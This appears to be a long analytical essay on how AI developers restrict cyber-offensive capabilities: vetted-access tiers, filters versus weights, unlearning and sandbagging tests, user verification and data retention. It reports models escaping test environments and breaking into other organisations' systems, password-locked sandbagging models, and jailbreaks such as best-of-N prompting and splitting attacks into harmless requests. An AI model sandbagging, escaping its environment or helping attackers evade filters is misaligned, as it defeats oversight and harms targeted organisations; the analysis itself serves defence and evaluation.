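
The August release lets us separate the effect of the filters from that of the weights. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together and bypassing logins. Sol complied with 1.5% of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. Relaxing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because the refusals came from the weights. But OpenAI designed the set to measure how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses,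 and Blue may help far more with ordinary security work. The React example suggests that it does, since Trusted Access was enough to get the exploit written.

OpenAI has not made it entirely clear how much it removes of the safeguards for Blue customers. The August announcement says the tier has safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", but later says that Blue removes the system-level guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also describes Blue as Sol without those guardrails. OpenAI's developer documentation calls the safeguards "calibrated", which suggests that some remain.

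Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber differ much more in what they refuse to do than in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, when each model had the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600. The weights of Sol, the public model, therefore contain much of the skill that Red customers get, but its refusals and OpenAI's filters keep most users from using that skill.

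Offering a separate cyber model didn't keep the most dangerous skills out of OpenAI's general one. In September, the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra reached Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reported that business users in Daybreak got Astra first, and that OpenAI planned a version with added cyber guardrails for paying ChatGPT users.

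GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, also with a Critical rating. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's test results. On a test of breaking into systems remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all. On a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI also claims GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

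OpenAI's scores from different months are hard to compare. In August, it found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. But in November it reported a score of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, lower than the 39.5% that SQ Magazine had reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber. By November OpenAI had built its own new implementation of the test, which may explain the difference. After such a change, it has to rerun the old versions to compare them fairly with the new ones.

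Separate training also gave OpenAI a chance to make its cyber model better at keeping to authorised targets. During the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so the company included a simulation of one such incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. Without special instructions in the prompt, GPT-5.6-Cyber had kept to the authorised targets in 94.49% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93%, a drop in the failure rate from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400.

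OpenAI kept the older model as well. The Indian Express reported that the company opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber to a selected group, and planned to give the rest GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but not how many of them have Red. It also doesn't say in its announcement or documentation for GPT-5.6-Cyber whether the servers hold a second full copy of the weights or add an adapter to Sol. The choice would considerably affect the cost of serving the model, since an adapter could share batches with ordinary Sol traffic, unlike a full copy.

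### Weaker cyber skills for everyone

Several Chinese developers have instead limited their models' capabilities for all users. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, although Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open models.

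The timing suggests government pressure as well as concern about misuse. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on deployment abroad. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards such capabilities as strategic assets. The developers also had safety reasons, because researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

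Reducing the skill itself makes sense for a developer that publishes weights, because account checks and server-side filters don't apply to downloaded copies. One way is to leave material on cyber offence out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called this a good balance between cost and effectiveness but added that no current method eliminates the risk. Ding and Anderson give no test scores for the reduced models, so it's hard to judge how much offensive ability they lost or whether they got worse at defensive work.

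DeepSeek's December policy requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model as a hosted service if its filters work, but withhold the weights if they are too dangerous without those filters. It would not have to train a weaker version, and its hosted customers would keep whatever the filters allow.

### What legitimate users lose

Under any of these policies, some legitimate users lose something they need. If a company doesn't offer its model for download, it shuts out people who can't send their data to someone else's server, such as a hospital that keeps its records on its own machines. They also lose the freedom to adapt the model or keep a copy that the provider can't change.

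If a company weakens the model itself, defenders can lose its help with building exploits, which they often need to find out how serious a flaw is. In its work on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers, along with proposed patches. If the model could find flaws but not exploit them, people would have had to do more of the work of judging severity. A user blocked by a filter can at least ask for approval, but approval doesn't help when the model's weights lack the skill.

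Approval doesn't solve everything either. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on the leading models. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers find even Daybreak Blue too limited and feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest where a good open model exists, because the restriction then slows defenders more than attackers.

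### When a separate version is worth its cost

The fair comparison is with the shared model under relaxed safeguards, because a company can offer that to approved users without training anything. Suppose a separate version has N users. Each gets v more value from it per year than from the shared model with relaxed safeguards, and costs c more to serve. If training, testing and upkeep cost F per year, the version is worthwhile when

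N(v − c) > F.

The right-hand side should also include the expected harm from misuse or theft of the more permissive model. OpenAI hasn't published enough to estimate these numbers, but its advice to customers fits the formula. v is small for code review, malware analysis and patching, and OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Exploit development and authorised break-in tests have a large v, because Sol refuses nearly all such requests even under Blue.

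Anthropic serves its public and vetted products from identical weights. OpenAI could have avoided much of F by also using one model, training Sol itself to refuse less and relying on filters to stop the public. But a jailbreak that got past those filters would then reach a model willing to help. Having a separate GPT-5.6-Cyber lets Sol keep its trained refusals as a second barrier. How much that protection is worth depends on how well the refusals hold up when a determined user tries to talk the model out of them.

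The case for separate weights would be stronger if the public version lacked the dangerous skill. A filter failure would then expose much less, and vetted users could still get the full model from the company's servers. OpenAI trains extra skill into a model for a few customers, while Tencent and Moonshot remove skill from the model everyone gets. A developer that did both would pay for two versions, and would need a way to remove the offensive skill without damaging defensive work that depends on the same knowledge.

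## What it means to restrict a capability

A developer that wants to remove an offensive skill from a model, or keep it from some users, first has to define that skill precisely. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, argues that evaluators treat benchmark scores as measurements of capability without having agreed on what "capability" means.

### Knowledge, capability, behaviour and access

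Suppose users ask three language models for a program that exploits a published flaw in a web server. A small model may explain the flaw correctly but never manage to write a working program, so it has the knowledge but lacks the capability. A larger model may write a working program when a user prompts it well and nothing blocks it, yet decline nearly every time someone simply asks. It has the capability, but its behaviour, meaning what it usually does, is to decline. A third model may write the program for anyone, while a filter deletes the answer unless the account belongs to a vetted security team. This model behaves the same way towards everybody, but only the vetted team has access, meaning the ability to get the program out of the deployed system.

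A model can also have a capability without the relevant knowledge in its weights. If a software flaw became public after training ended, a model that programs well may still write an exploit for it once a user pastes in a description.

A model that refuses to write an exploit and one that tries and fails both score zero, so the score alone doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, and criticises tests that confuse this with what the system tends to do or refuses to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's older distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how the capacity shows on a particular occasion). A model may fail a test because of the prompt's format, just as a child may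 fail a psychological test because she misunderstands the question.

A single success also proves little about a model's capability, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. In principle, even a very weak model could produce a working exploit by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability by the probability of success on a task. Below a tiny threshold, ε, success is practically impossible, and above a higher threshold, δ, the model solves the task reliably. In between, it succeeds occasionally, which may be useless to an ordinary customer but enough for someone who can try a thousand times.

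### Why least privilege fits files better than skills

The principle of least privilege dates from a time when many people shared one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact and leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse. In one example, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but only a boarding agent can print the full passenger list for a flight.

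The rule works for the airline because the passenger list is a separate, named object. Saltzer and Schroeder treat stored information as "mutually exclusive partitions". The designer puts a wall around each partition and a guard at its door to check who may enter. Everything inside a partition gets the same protection.

A model's skills aren't stored separately. Many of the same weights help it exploit a flaw and repair it, and nobody has a list of which weights serve which skill, so a designer doesn't know where to separate one skill from another. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise any mechanism that several users share and all depend on, and one set of weights serving every customer is an extreme case of such a mechanism.

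Saltzer and Schroeder's approach also fits language models poorly because it mostly covers direct access, in which a program reads the stored data itself. They largely set aside indirect access, such as asking a database for the average of numbers that the user isn't allowed to see, and called this omission perhaps the chief defect of their approach. API customers have only indirect access to a model. They don't read its weights, but the answers to their questions may draw on anything the weights contain.

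*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows mathematically that it can be impossible to make something useful for one task and nothing else. It considers someone who shares a learned summary of some data instead of the data itself, and wants the summary to serve only one task. If the right answer to that task is inherently uncertain, any summary that is useful for it must also leak information about something else. Because this result is about data, it doesn't prove that a developer can't separate exploiting flaws from repairing them.

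### Privilege as reachable computation

Rauba and colleagues' notion of privilege, the computation that a model can reach during a forward pass, needs no partitions. To make it exact, they give the server a setting g, which it can change for each request. An operation T_g turns the stored weights θ into the effective weights for that request:

θ(g) = T_g(θ).

At the maximum setting, T_g leaves the weights unchanged. Rauba and colleagues also require that if g₁ is no higher than g₂, the model can reach at g₂ every computation it can reach at g₁.

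They list four requirements for such a system:

1. The deployer can set privilege precisely and reversibly, using one system that runs at many levels.
2. A lower setting really restricts which internal computations the model can reach.
3. Changing the setting produces a stable trade-off between privilege and usefulness, so that the deployer can look for the best point.
4. The setting affects different tasks and different parts of the model differently.

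A system prompt loosely meets the first requirement and fails the second. Routing a question to a weaker model restricts the computation but requires a second model. The fourth requirement is probably the most important for safety. A control that weakens every capability equally gives the untrusted user a worse model, but the dangerous skill may be among the last that the model loses.

The ordering condition does not guarantee that a higher setting is better at every task. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two parts, A + B, and the low setting switches B off. The high setting includes the low one only in the sense that B could have been zero, but training has already fixed B and the user can't change it. The two settings are therefore different models, and either could be better at a given task. If B produces the model's refusals, lowering the privilege makes the model more willing to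 help an attacker. Rauba and colleagues say only that they "generally expect" average performance to rise with g. They also say there is no reason to believe that one level of their own control, which switches off part of each weight matrix, corresponds to one recognisable ability.

### Signal, decision and enforcement

The same paper divides the work of restricting a request among three layers. A monitor computes signals s(x) from the request x, such as how risky it looks. An allocator, a decision rule φ, turns the signals into a setting g = φ(s(x)). An enforcer applies the setting inside the forward pass, so the model runs with weights T_g(θ).

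This division is useful even for systems that don't modify the model's computation. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, the signals are the account and the access field in the request, the decision is whether OpenAI has approved that account for that tier, and enforcement means applying relaxed filters or serving a different model. When an attacker gets an exploit out of such a system, the company can ask which layer failed. The account may have been stolen, the rule may have been too generous, or the enforcement may have let through output it should have blocked, which is the only one of the three failures that a better filter fixes.

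A server can also use signals from inside the model to classify a request. *Structured but Silent* (2026) sorts requests by what they require of a system, along three axes called source, transformation and world effect. Simple classifiers that read the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got all three right for 94% of 920 test requests before the model had written anything. The most informative layers were at or before the middle of the model. A server that used the deepest of them would already have run half the layers, so it would have to restrict the remaining ones or start again. These classifiers can identify what a request needs, but not whether the person asking should have it.

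For the allocator, Rauba and colleagues propose choosing the lowest average setting that still achieves a target level of performance:

minimise E[g(x)], subject to E[score] ≥ u₀.

This rule avoids using a higher setting than a request needs, but it doesn't account for harm. A dangerous request could succeed at a low setting if it is easy, while a harmless algebra problem would get a high setting if it is hard. The allocator can consider a user's role or a risk level, but in the experiments it received only the prompt. To restrict exploits, a company would have to add a limit based on the account or the subject.

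### Whether a filter restricts a capability

A filter doesn't change the model's computation, so Rauba and colleagues conclude that it doesn't restrict the capability. Even if a company finds that its deployed system almost never gives a harmful answer, it can't infer that the model is unable to produce one.

One objection is that only the outputs of the whole system matter, because API customers never hold the weights. On this view, if no request they can send will produce an exploit, it makes no difference to them what the weights contain.

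The reply is that filters make mistakes and customers can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 63%.

Rauba and colleagues use this formula with p taken from the model without its filter, but an API customer faces the filtered system. If the filter misses one harmful answer in a hundred, p falls to 0.00001. A thousand attempts then have a 1% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 100,000 to get back to 63%. A provider has a good chance of noticing that many attempts, and OpenAI already cuts off organisations that keep sending high-risk requests.

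Real attempts aren't independent either. A filter that misses one odd phrasing may miss it every time, so finding that phrasing once can give an attacker lasting access. If the filter reliably detects a topic, repeated attempts don't help. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy with an exploit, because it either works or doesn't, but much harder for an amateur with a chemical recipe.

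Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get around a protection its work factor, and suggested comparing it with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Trying them all would take a person at a keyboard a long time, but a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second. They warned that designers often can't calculate the work factor, because attackers look for a mistake in the design instead of trying every possibility. Most jailbreaks exploit such mistakes, so the calculation is more useful for attackers who simply keep trying than for clever ones.

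The formula also applies to computation-level control, because a model with some of its computation switched off still has some p. In an appendix, Rauba and colleagues claim that repeated querying can't recover a suppressed capability unless the server raises the privilege, but in their impact statement they allow that adaptive prompting might. The impact statement is more plausible, because the definition of reachability doesn't require p to be zero.

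For a customer who reaches the model through a working API, I think the objection is right, and we should measure the whole system while determined people try to defeat it.

 

The contents of the weights matter when that barrier fails or doesn't apply. A thief may copy the weights, a partner may run the model without all the filters, or the developer may want to publish the weights. DeepSeek's separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights reflect the same distinction.

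The distinction also affects what a company can claim. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy, increasingly rest on tests showing that a model can't do something dangerous. A filter can support the claim that customers won't get the dangerous output, but not the claim that the model can't produce it.

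### Shared skills, derived facts and assembled tasks

All of these definitions are hard to apply to a general skill such as reading code. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the intruder and the engineer both need the key to the same vault. In Rauba and colleagues' terms, the fourth requirement fails to the extent that the permitted and forbidden tasks use the same computation. The developer can restrict a narrower, later step, such as writing the working exploit, but even that is largely ordinary programming. Otherwise the developer has to leave the capability intact and restrict access to it.

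A different problem arises when someone can deduce a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Suppose a database hides individual salaries but gives averages. Five colleagues earn $60,000 on average, and four of them earn $55,000 on average. The fifth must earn 5 × 60,000 − 4 × 55,000, or $80,000. Saltzer and Schroeder knew that people could discover protected data through such statistical tests, but left the problem to other research.

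A language model can infer forbidden facts from permitted ones in any subject it understands. Even if a developer deletes a forbidden fact from the weights, the model may still work it out, perhaps from documents that the user supplies. To prevent this by changing the model, the developer would have to delete permitted facts as well or make the model worse at reasoning. An output filter has an advantage here because it can recognise the conclusion however the model reached it.

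A filter that checks requests one at a time works less well when a user assembles a harmful task from harmless pieces. Someone might ask for a script that reads a list of addresses, then for one that sends web requests, then for help with an error message, and combine the answers into an attack tool. No single answer contains anything forbidden, and each request may need only a low privilege setting, but the user and the model together have a dangerous capability.

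To restrict a capability that a user can assemble from harmless-looking requests, the provider has to track the user's requests over time. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that tracked the classification level of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those levels. That rule would miss an attack tool assembled from outputs labeled "harmless", because the highest label among them is still "harmless". The provider would need rules about combinations of outputs, and a careful user could evade those by spreading the requests over several accounts or companies.

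### Testing whether an ability is missing

A developer that has tried to remove an ability from a model needs to know whether the ability is gone or the model just doesn't express it. The easiest test is better prompting. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models after unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget chosen material. On the phrasings used in training, some of them matched a model never trained on the facts, so they seemed to have forgotten them. On new paraphrases, they still assigned the facts much higher probability than that model would, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17.

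Supplying the start of an answer can also recover information that a model was trained to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) asked a model for a fictitious author's name, which it was supposed to have forgotten. When the experimenters wrote the opening of the answer and left only the name to fill in, leakage rose to about 0.9, where 1 is complete leakage. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the name in the model.

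Failure to find an ability by prompting is only weak evidence that a model lacks it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed what they could do. These two did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was there. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, prompting and examining internal states. It found one, missed the other and wrongly classified all three ordinary models as sandbaggers.

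Researchers usually examine a model's internal states by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the numbers inside the model. Rauba and colleagues did this with a small model that they had trained to judge whether the brackets in a string balance. When they told the model to refuse and write a poem about the moon, its accuracy fell to near chance, but a probe could still read the right answer from its last layer, so the model had computed the answer without giving it. Under their strictest restriction, the probe failed too, and they concluded that the capability was gone.

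That conclusion is stronger than a probe can support. As *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) explains, a successful linear probe gives a lower bound on what the internal state carries, and only if the tester compares its accuracy with a suitable baseline. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read. Rauba and colleagues didn't check whether a little retraining would bring the ability back. Probes can also raise false alarms. In the contest, the first team trained odd habits into some models, such as overusing double negatives, which misled the probes.

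Further training is the strongest of the common tests. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the second team still classified only two of the five models correctly when training was allowed. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons.

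The honest models' improvement shows the main weakness of this test: training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training data. For each example, they record the model's loss (how badly it predicts the answer) just before it trains on it, and subtract the finished model's loss on new data. The sum of these differences is the excess description length.

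Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end up perfect. One gets there after three examples and has taken in about 6 bits, so it probably had the ability already. The other improves steadily over a thousand examples and has taken in about 1,000 bits, so it probably learned the ability. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that this inference doesn't always hold, since a single example can sometimes settle which of many possible rules is right.

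Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to leave them out of the training text. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) trained models on paragraphs that were related to an erased concept but didn't directly answer the test questions. If the models could then answer those questions again, the paper counted the knowledge as suppressed rather than removed. This works for isolated facts but is less convincing when a model could infer the answers from the new paragraphs.

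Testers can sometimes unlock an ability without changing the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that, on multiple-choice questions, altering internal states during the forward pass worked as well as further training across eleven password-locked models. The evidence for writing code comes from only three models, all specialised in programming. Further training remains the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

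| Test | What a positive result shows | Can an API customer try it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompting | The deployed system can already do it | Yes |
| Linear probe | The information is present, though the model may not use it | No |
| Altered internal states | The ability was there but locked | No |
| Further training | The ability was hidden, or was easy to teach | Only if the provider offers training for that model |

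An API customer can rephrase a request, add examples, ask repeatedly and, on some services, write the start of the answer. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that changing only the prompt is a better test of a deployed model than further training, which in effect produces a new model. It found that prompts emphasising certain key words could recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. If prompting fails, though, the customer often can't tell whether the ability is missing, locked or blocked by a filter. To find out, outside testers need the company to give them deeper access, as OpenAI did when it let SecureBio test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer refusals.

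## Knowing who is asking and for what purpose

Even if a company could precisely switch a capability on or off for each request, it would still have to decide which requests should get it.

Suppose someone pastes part of a web server's code into a chat and asks, "This function copies a file name into a fixed block of memory without checking its length. Could an attacker use that to run code on the server, and how?" The sender might be the server's maintainer, deciding whether to fix the flaw tonight or next month. It might be a tester whom a bank has hired to break into its systems, which include this server. Or it might be an intruder who has noticed that the bank uses it. Any of them could send this message, and the same answer would help them all.

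The tester's request is legitimate because the bank agreed to it in a contract, but the model has no access to that contract. Later messages only help a little in telling who is asking. The maintainer will probably ask for a patch, but the tester and the intruder will both want a working exploit. Both may also ask how to avoid setting off alarms, since banks sometimes hire testers to find out whether security staff notice a break-in.

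*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a "grey zone" of requests whose harm depends on who is asking and why. One example is the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A system that can't tell them apart must either answer both or refuse both. Some systems try to infer who is asking and why from the conversation, but users can lie about both.

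Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the problem exact:

odds of harm given the text = odds of harm beforehand × P(text | harmful user) / P(text | harmless user).

If intruders and maintainers are equally likely to write a given question, the last fraction is 1, and the question gives the provider no evidence about which group sent it.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

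Some requests do look suspicious, and a company can train a classifier to find them. But harmful requests are probably a tiny share of the total. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, that the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones (its recall), and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 10 million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 10,000 of them.

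So only about 1 in 100 flags is right (99 of roughly 10,100). The classifier isn't bad, since a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 990 (0.99/0.001), but those odds started at 1 to 99,999. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

The same classifier does much better among users who misuse the model more often.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
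|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Facts about the user can therefore be useful even if they don't reveal the purpose of a request, because they change the provider's starting estimate of how likely each possible purpose is.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier can tell from the text which requests are harmful. If half the harmful requests read exactly like ordinary ones, the classifier can't flag them without also flagging the ordinary requests they match, and training can't give it 99% recall with so few false alarms.

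Whether a 1% hit rate is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. Blocking flagged requests, or passing them to a weaker model, inconveniences customers on 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Closing accounts on the same evidence would mostly punish innocent customers. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

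Counting flags per account gives better evidence than a single flag. A harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests should get about one false flag, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 10 million. An intruder who sends 20 harmful requests would get about 20 flags. In practice the errors cluster, because some harmless customers, such as security testers, routinely send requests that look suspicious. The count is also useful only if the provider can tell which requests came from the same person.

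### What a provider can find out about the user

A provider has several sources of information besides the text, and each can fail.

| Signal | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity | A real person passed an identity check | Someone else may be using the account, and a name doesn't reveal a purpose |
| Organisation | The customer is a bank or a security company | One account may cover thousands of staff and contractors |
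| Payment | A bank knows who owns the card | Thieves use stolen cards, and one company may pay for many users |
| History | Earlier requests form a pattern | New accounts have none, and the provider may not keep it |
| Stated purpose | What the user claims to be doing | Anyone can type a false claim |
| Attached tools | The model can scan a network, not just write text | Testers and intruders use the same tools, and a user can run the answer elsewhere |

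An API key proves only that the sender has the key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief with a bank's key also benefits from the bank's good reputation, so the accounts a provider trusts most are the most valuable to steal. Restricting a key to registered internet addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, stops a thief from using it elsewhere but doesn't stop a dishonest employee in the customer's office. Colleagues may also share a key, and an automated agent may use it with nobody at the keyboard.

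Resellers and apps make it harder for the provider to know who is using the model. A person may type into an app whose maker sends the request to Amazon Bedrock, which runs the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that rules about who may use a model have to cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that routes text to the model, as well as direct logins. Even if the app attaches an identifier for each end user, the provider has to trust the app maker to know who that person is.

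Cloud platforms can pass some information back to model providers. Amazon's cloud customers can't use Fable 5 on Bedrock under the default data setting. According to AWS, they have to choose a setting that instructs Amazon to retain data and share it with model providers as those providers require. These records show what the app sent, but they may contain no information about who was using the app.

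### Tasks divided between conversations

A provider needs records of earlier conversations to recognise a task that a user has split into harmless-looking requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the questions may point to a planned attack.

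Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each version separately can't detect that it is one of hundreds.

The provider has no such records for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, even though bad actors may test safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts.

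In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models with similar capabilities for 30 days, including when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default, its staff can't read the records. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

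OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem and can act on it, but its staff don't see the text.

Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's automated systems search them, and any flags go to the customer's staff for review. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the system will be introduced gradually from autumn 2026. In the meantime, some eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, which reopens part of the gap that Anthropic's June policy closed.

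Sending the flags to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It's less reassuring if the customer's own staff are misusing the model. Neither system helps against an attacker who spreads the questions over several companies' models.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to separate its users by nationality, which the company hadn't checked. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export control directive on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)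 reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone and left its other models running.

In its statement that day, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". In a post on 30 June, it said it had disabled them for everyone, rather than only for the barred users, because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Neither statement mentions cost, resellers or the fact that customers share a set of weights.

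A second set of weights wouldn't have solved the problem Anthropic described, because the company would still have needed to know which users to send to it. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have satisfied the order either, because it covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers might have to run their own checks, since a company could also break the rules if its foreign employees used an internal tool connected to Fable.

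The order also arose from a dual-use request. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is what a maintainer would ask. The company reported that the letter contained no details of the government's security concern.

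Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the research, also rejected the case for the order. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

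On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users of every nationality got the stricter filter, and the post announcing Fable's return mentions no nationality check.

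### Proposals for matching access to users

If the text doesn't settle a request, a provider can look for facts about the user that are harder to fake. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and letting verified users unlock them:

1. Experts help the provider sort sensitive material into categories by subject and risk.
2. The provider chooses a check for each category. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and material on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.
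3. When the model writes an answer, a classifier works out which category it belongs to.
4. The server checks whether the user has passed the check for that category. If not, it can refuse, or it can allow the answer and keep a more detailed log when the classifier is unsure.

Verification gives legitimate users a way to get answers to requests that a provider now refuses, but it adds a burden to requests that the provider already answers. Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude version, which requires verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. By comparison, one existing filter system wrongly refuses about 0.5%. An identity check costs less than $2 per user.

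Most of that 0.85% presumably comes from biologists, doctors and students, so the burden on them would be greater than the average suggests. A certificate shows that someone has permission to handle dangerous material, but not what they intend to do with an answer. Wybitul presents the scheme as a high-level proposal and hasn't tested it, so "will solve" in the title is too strong.

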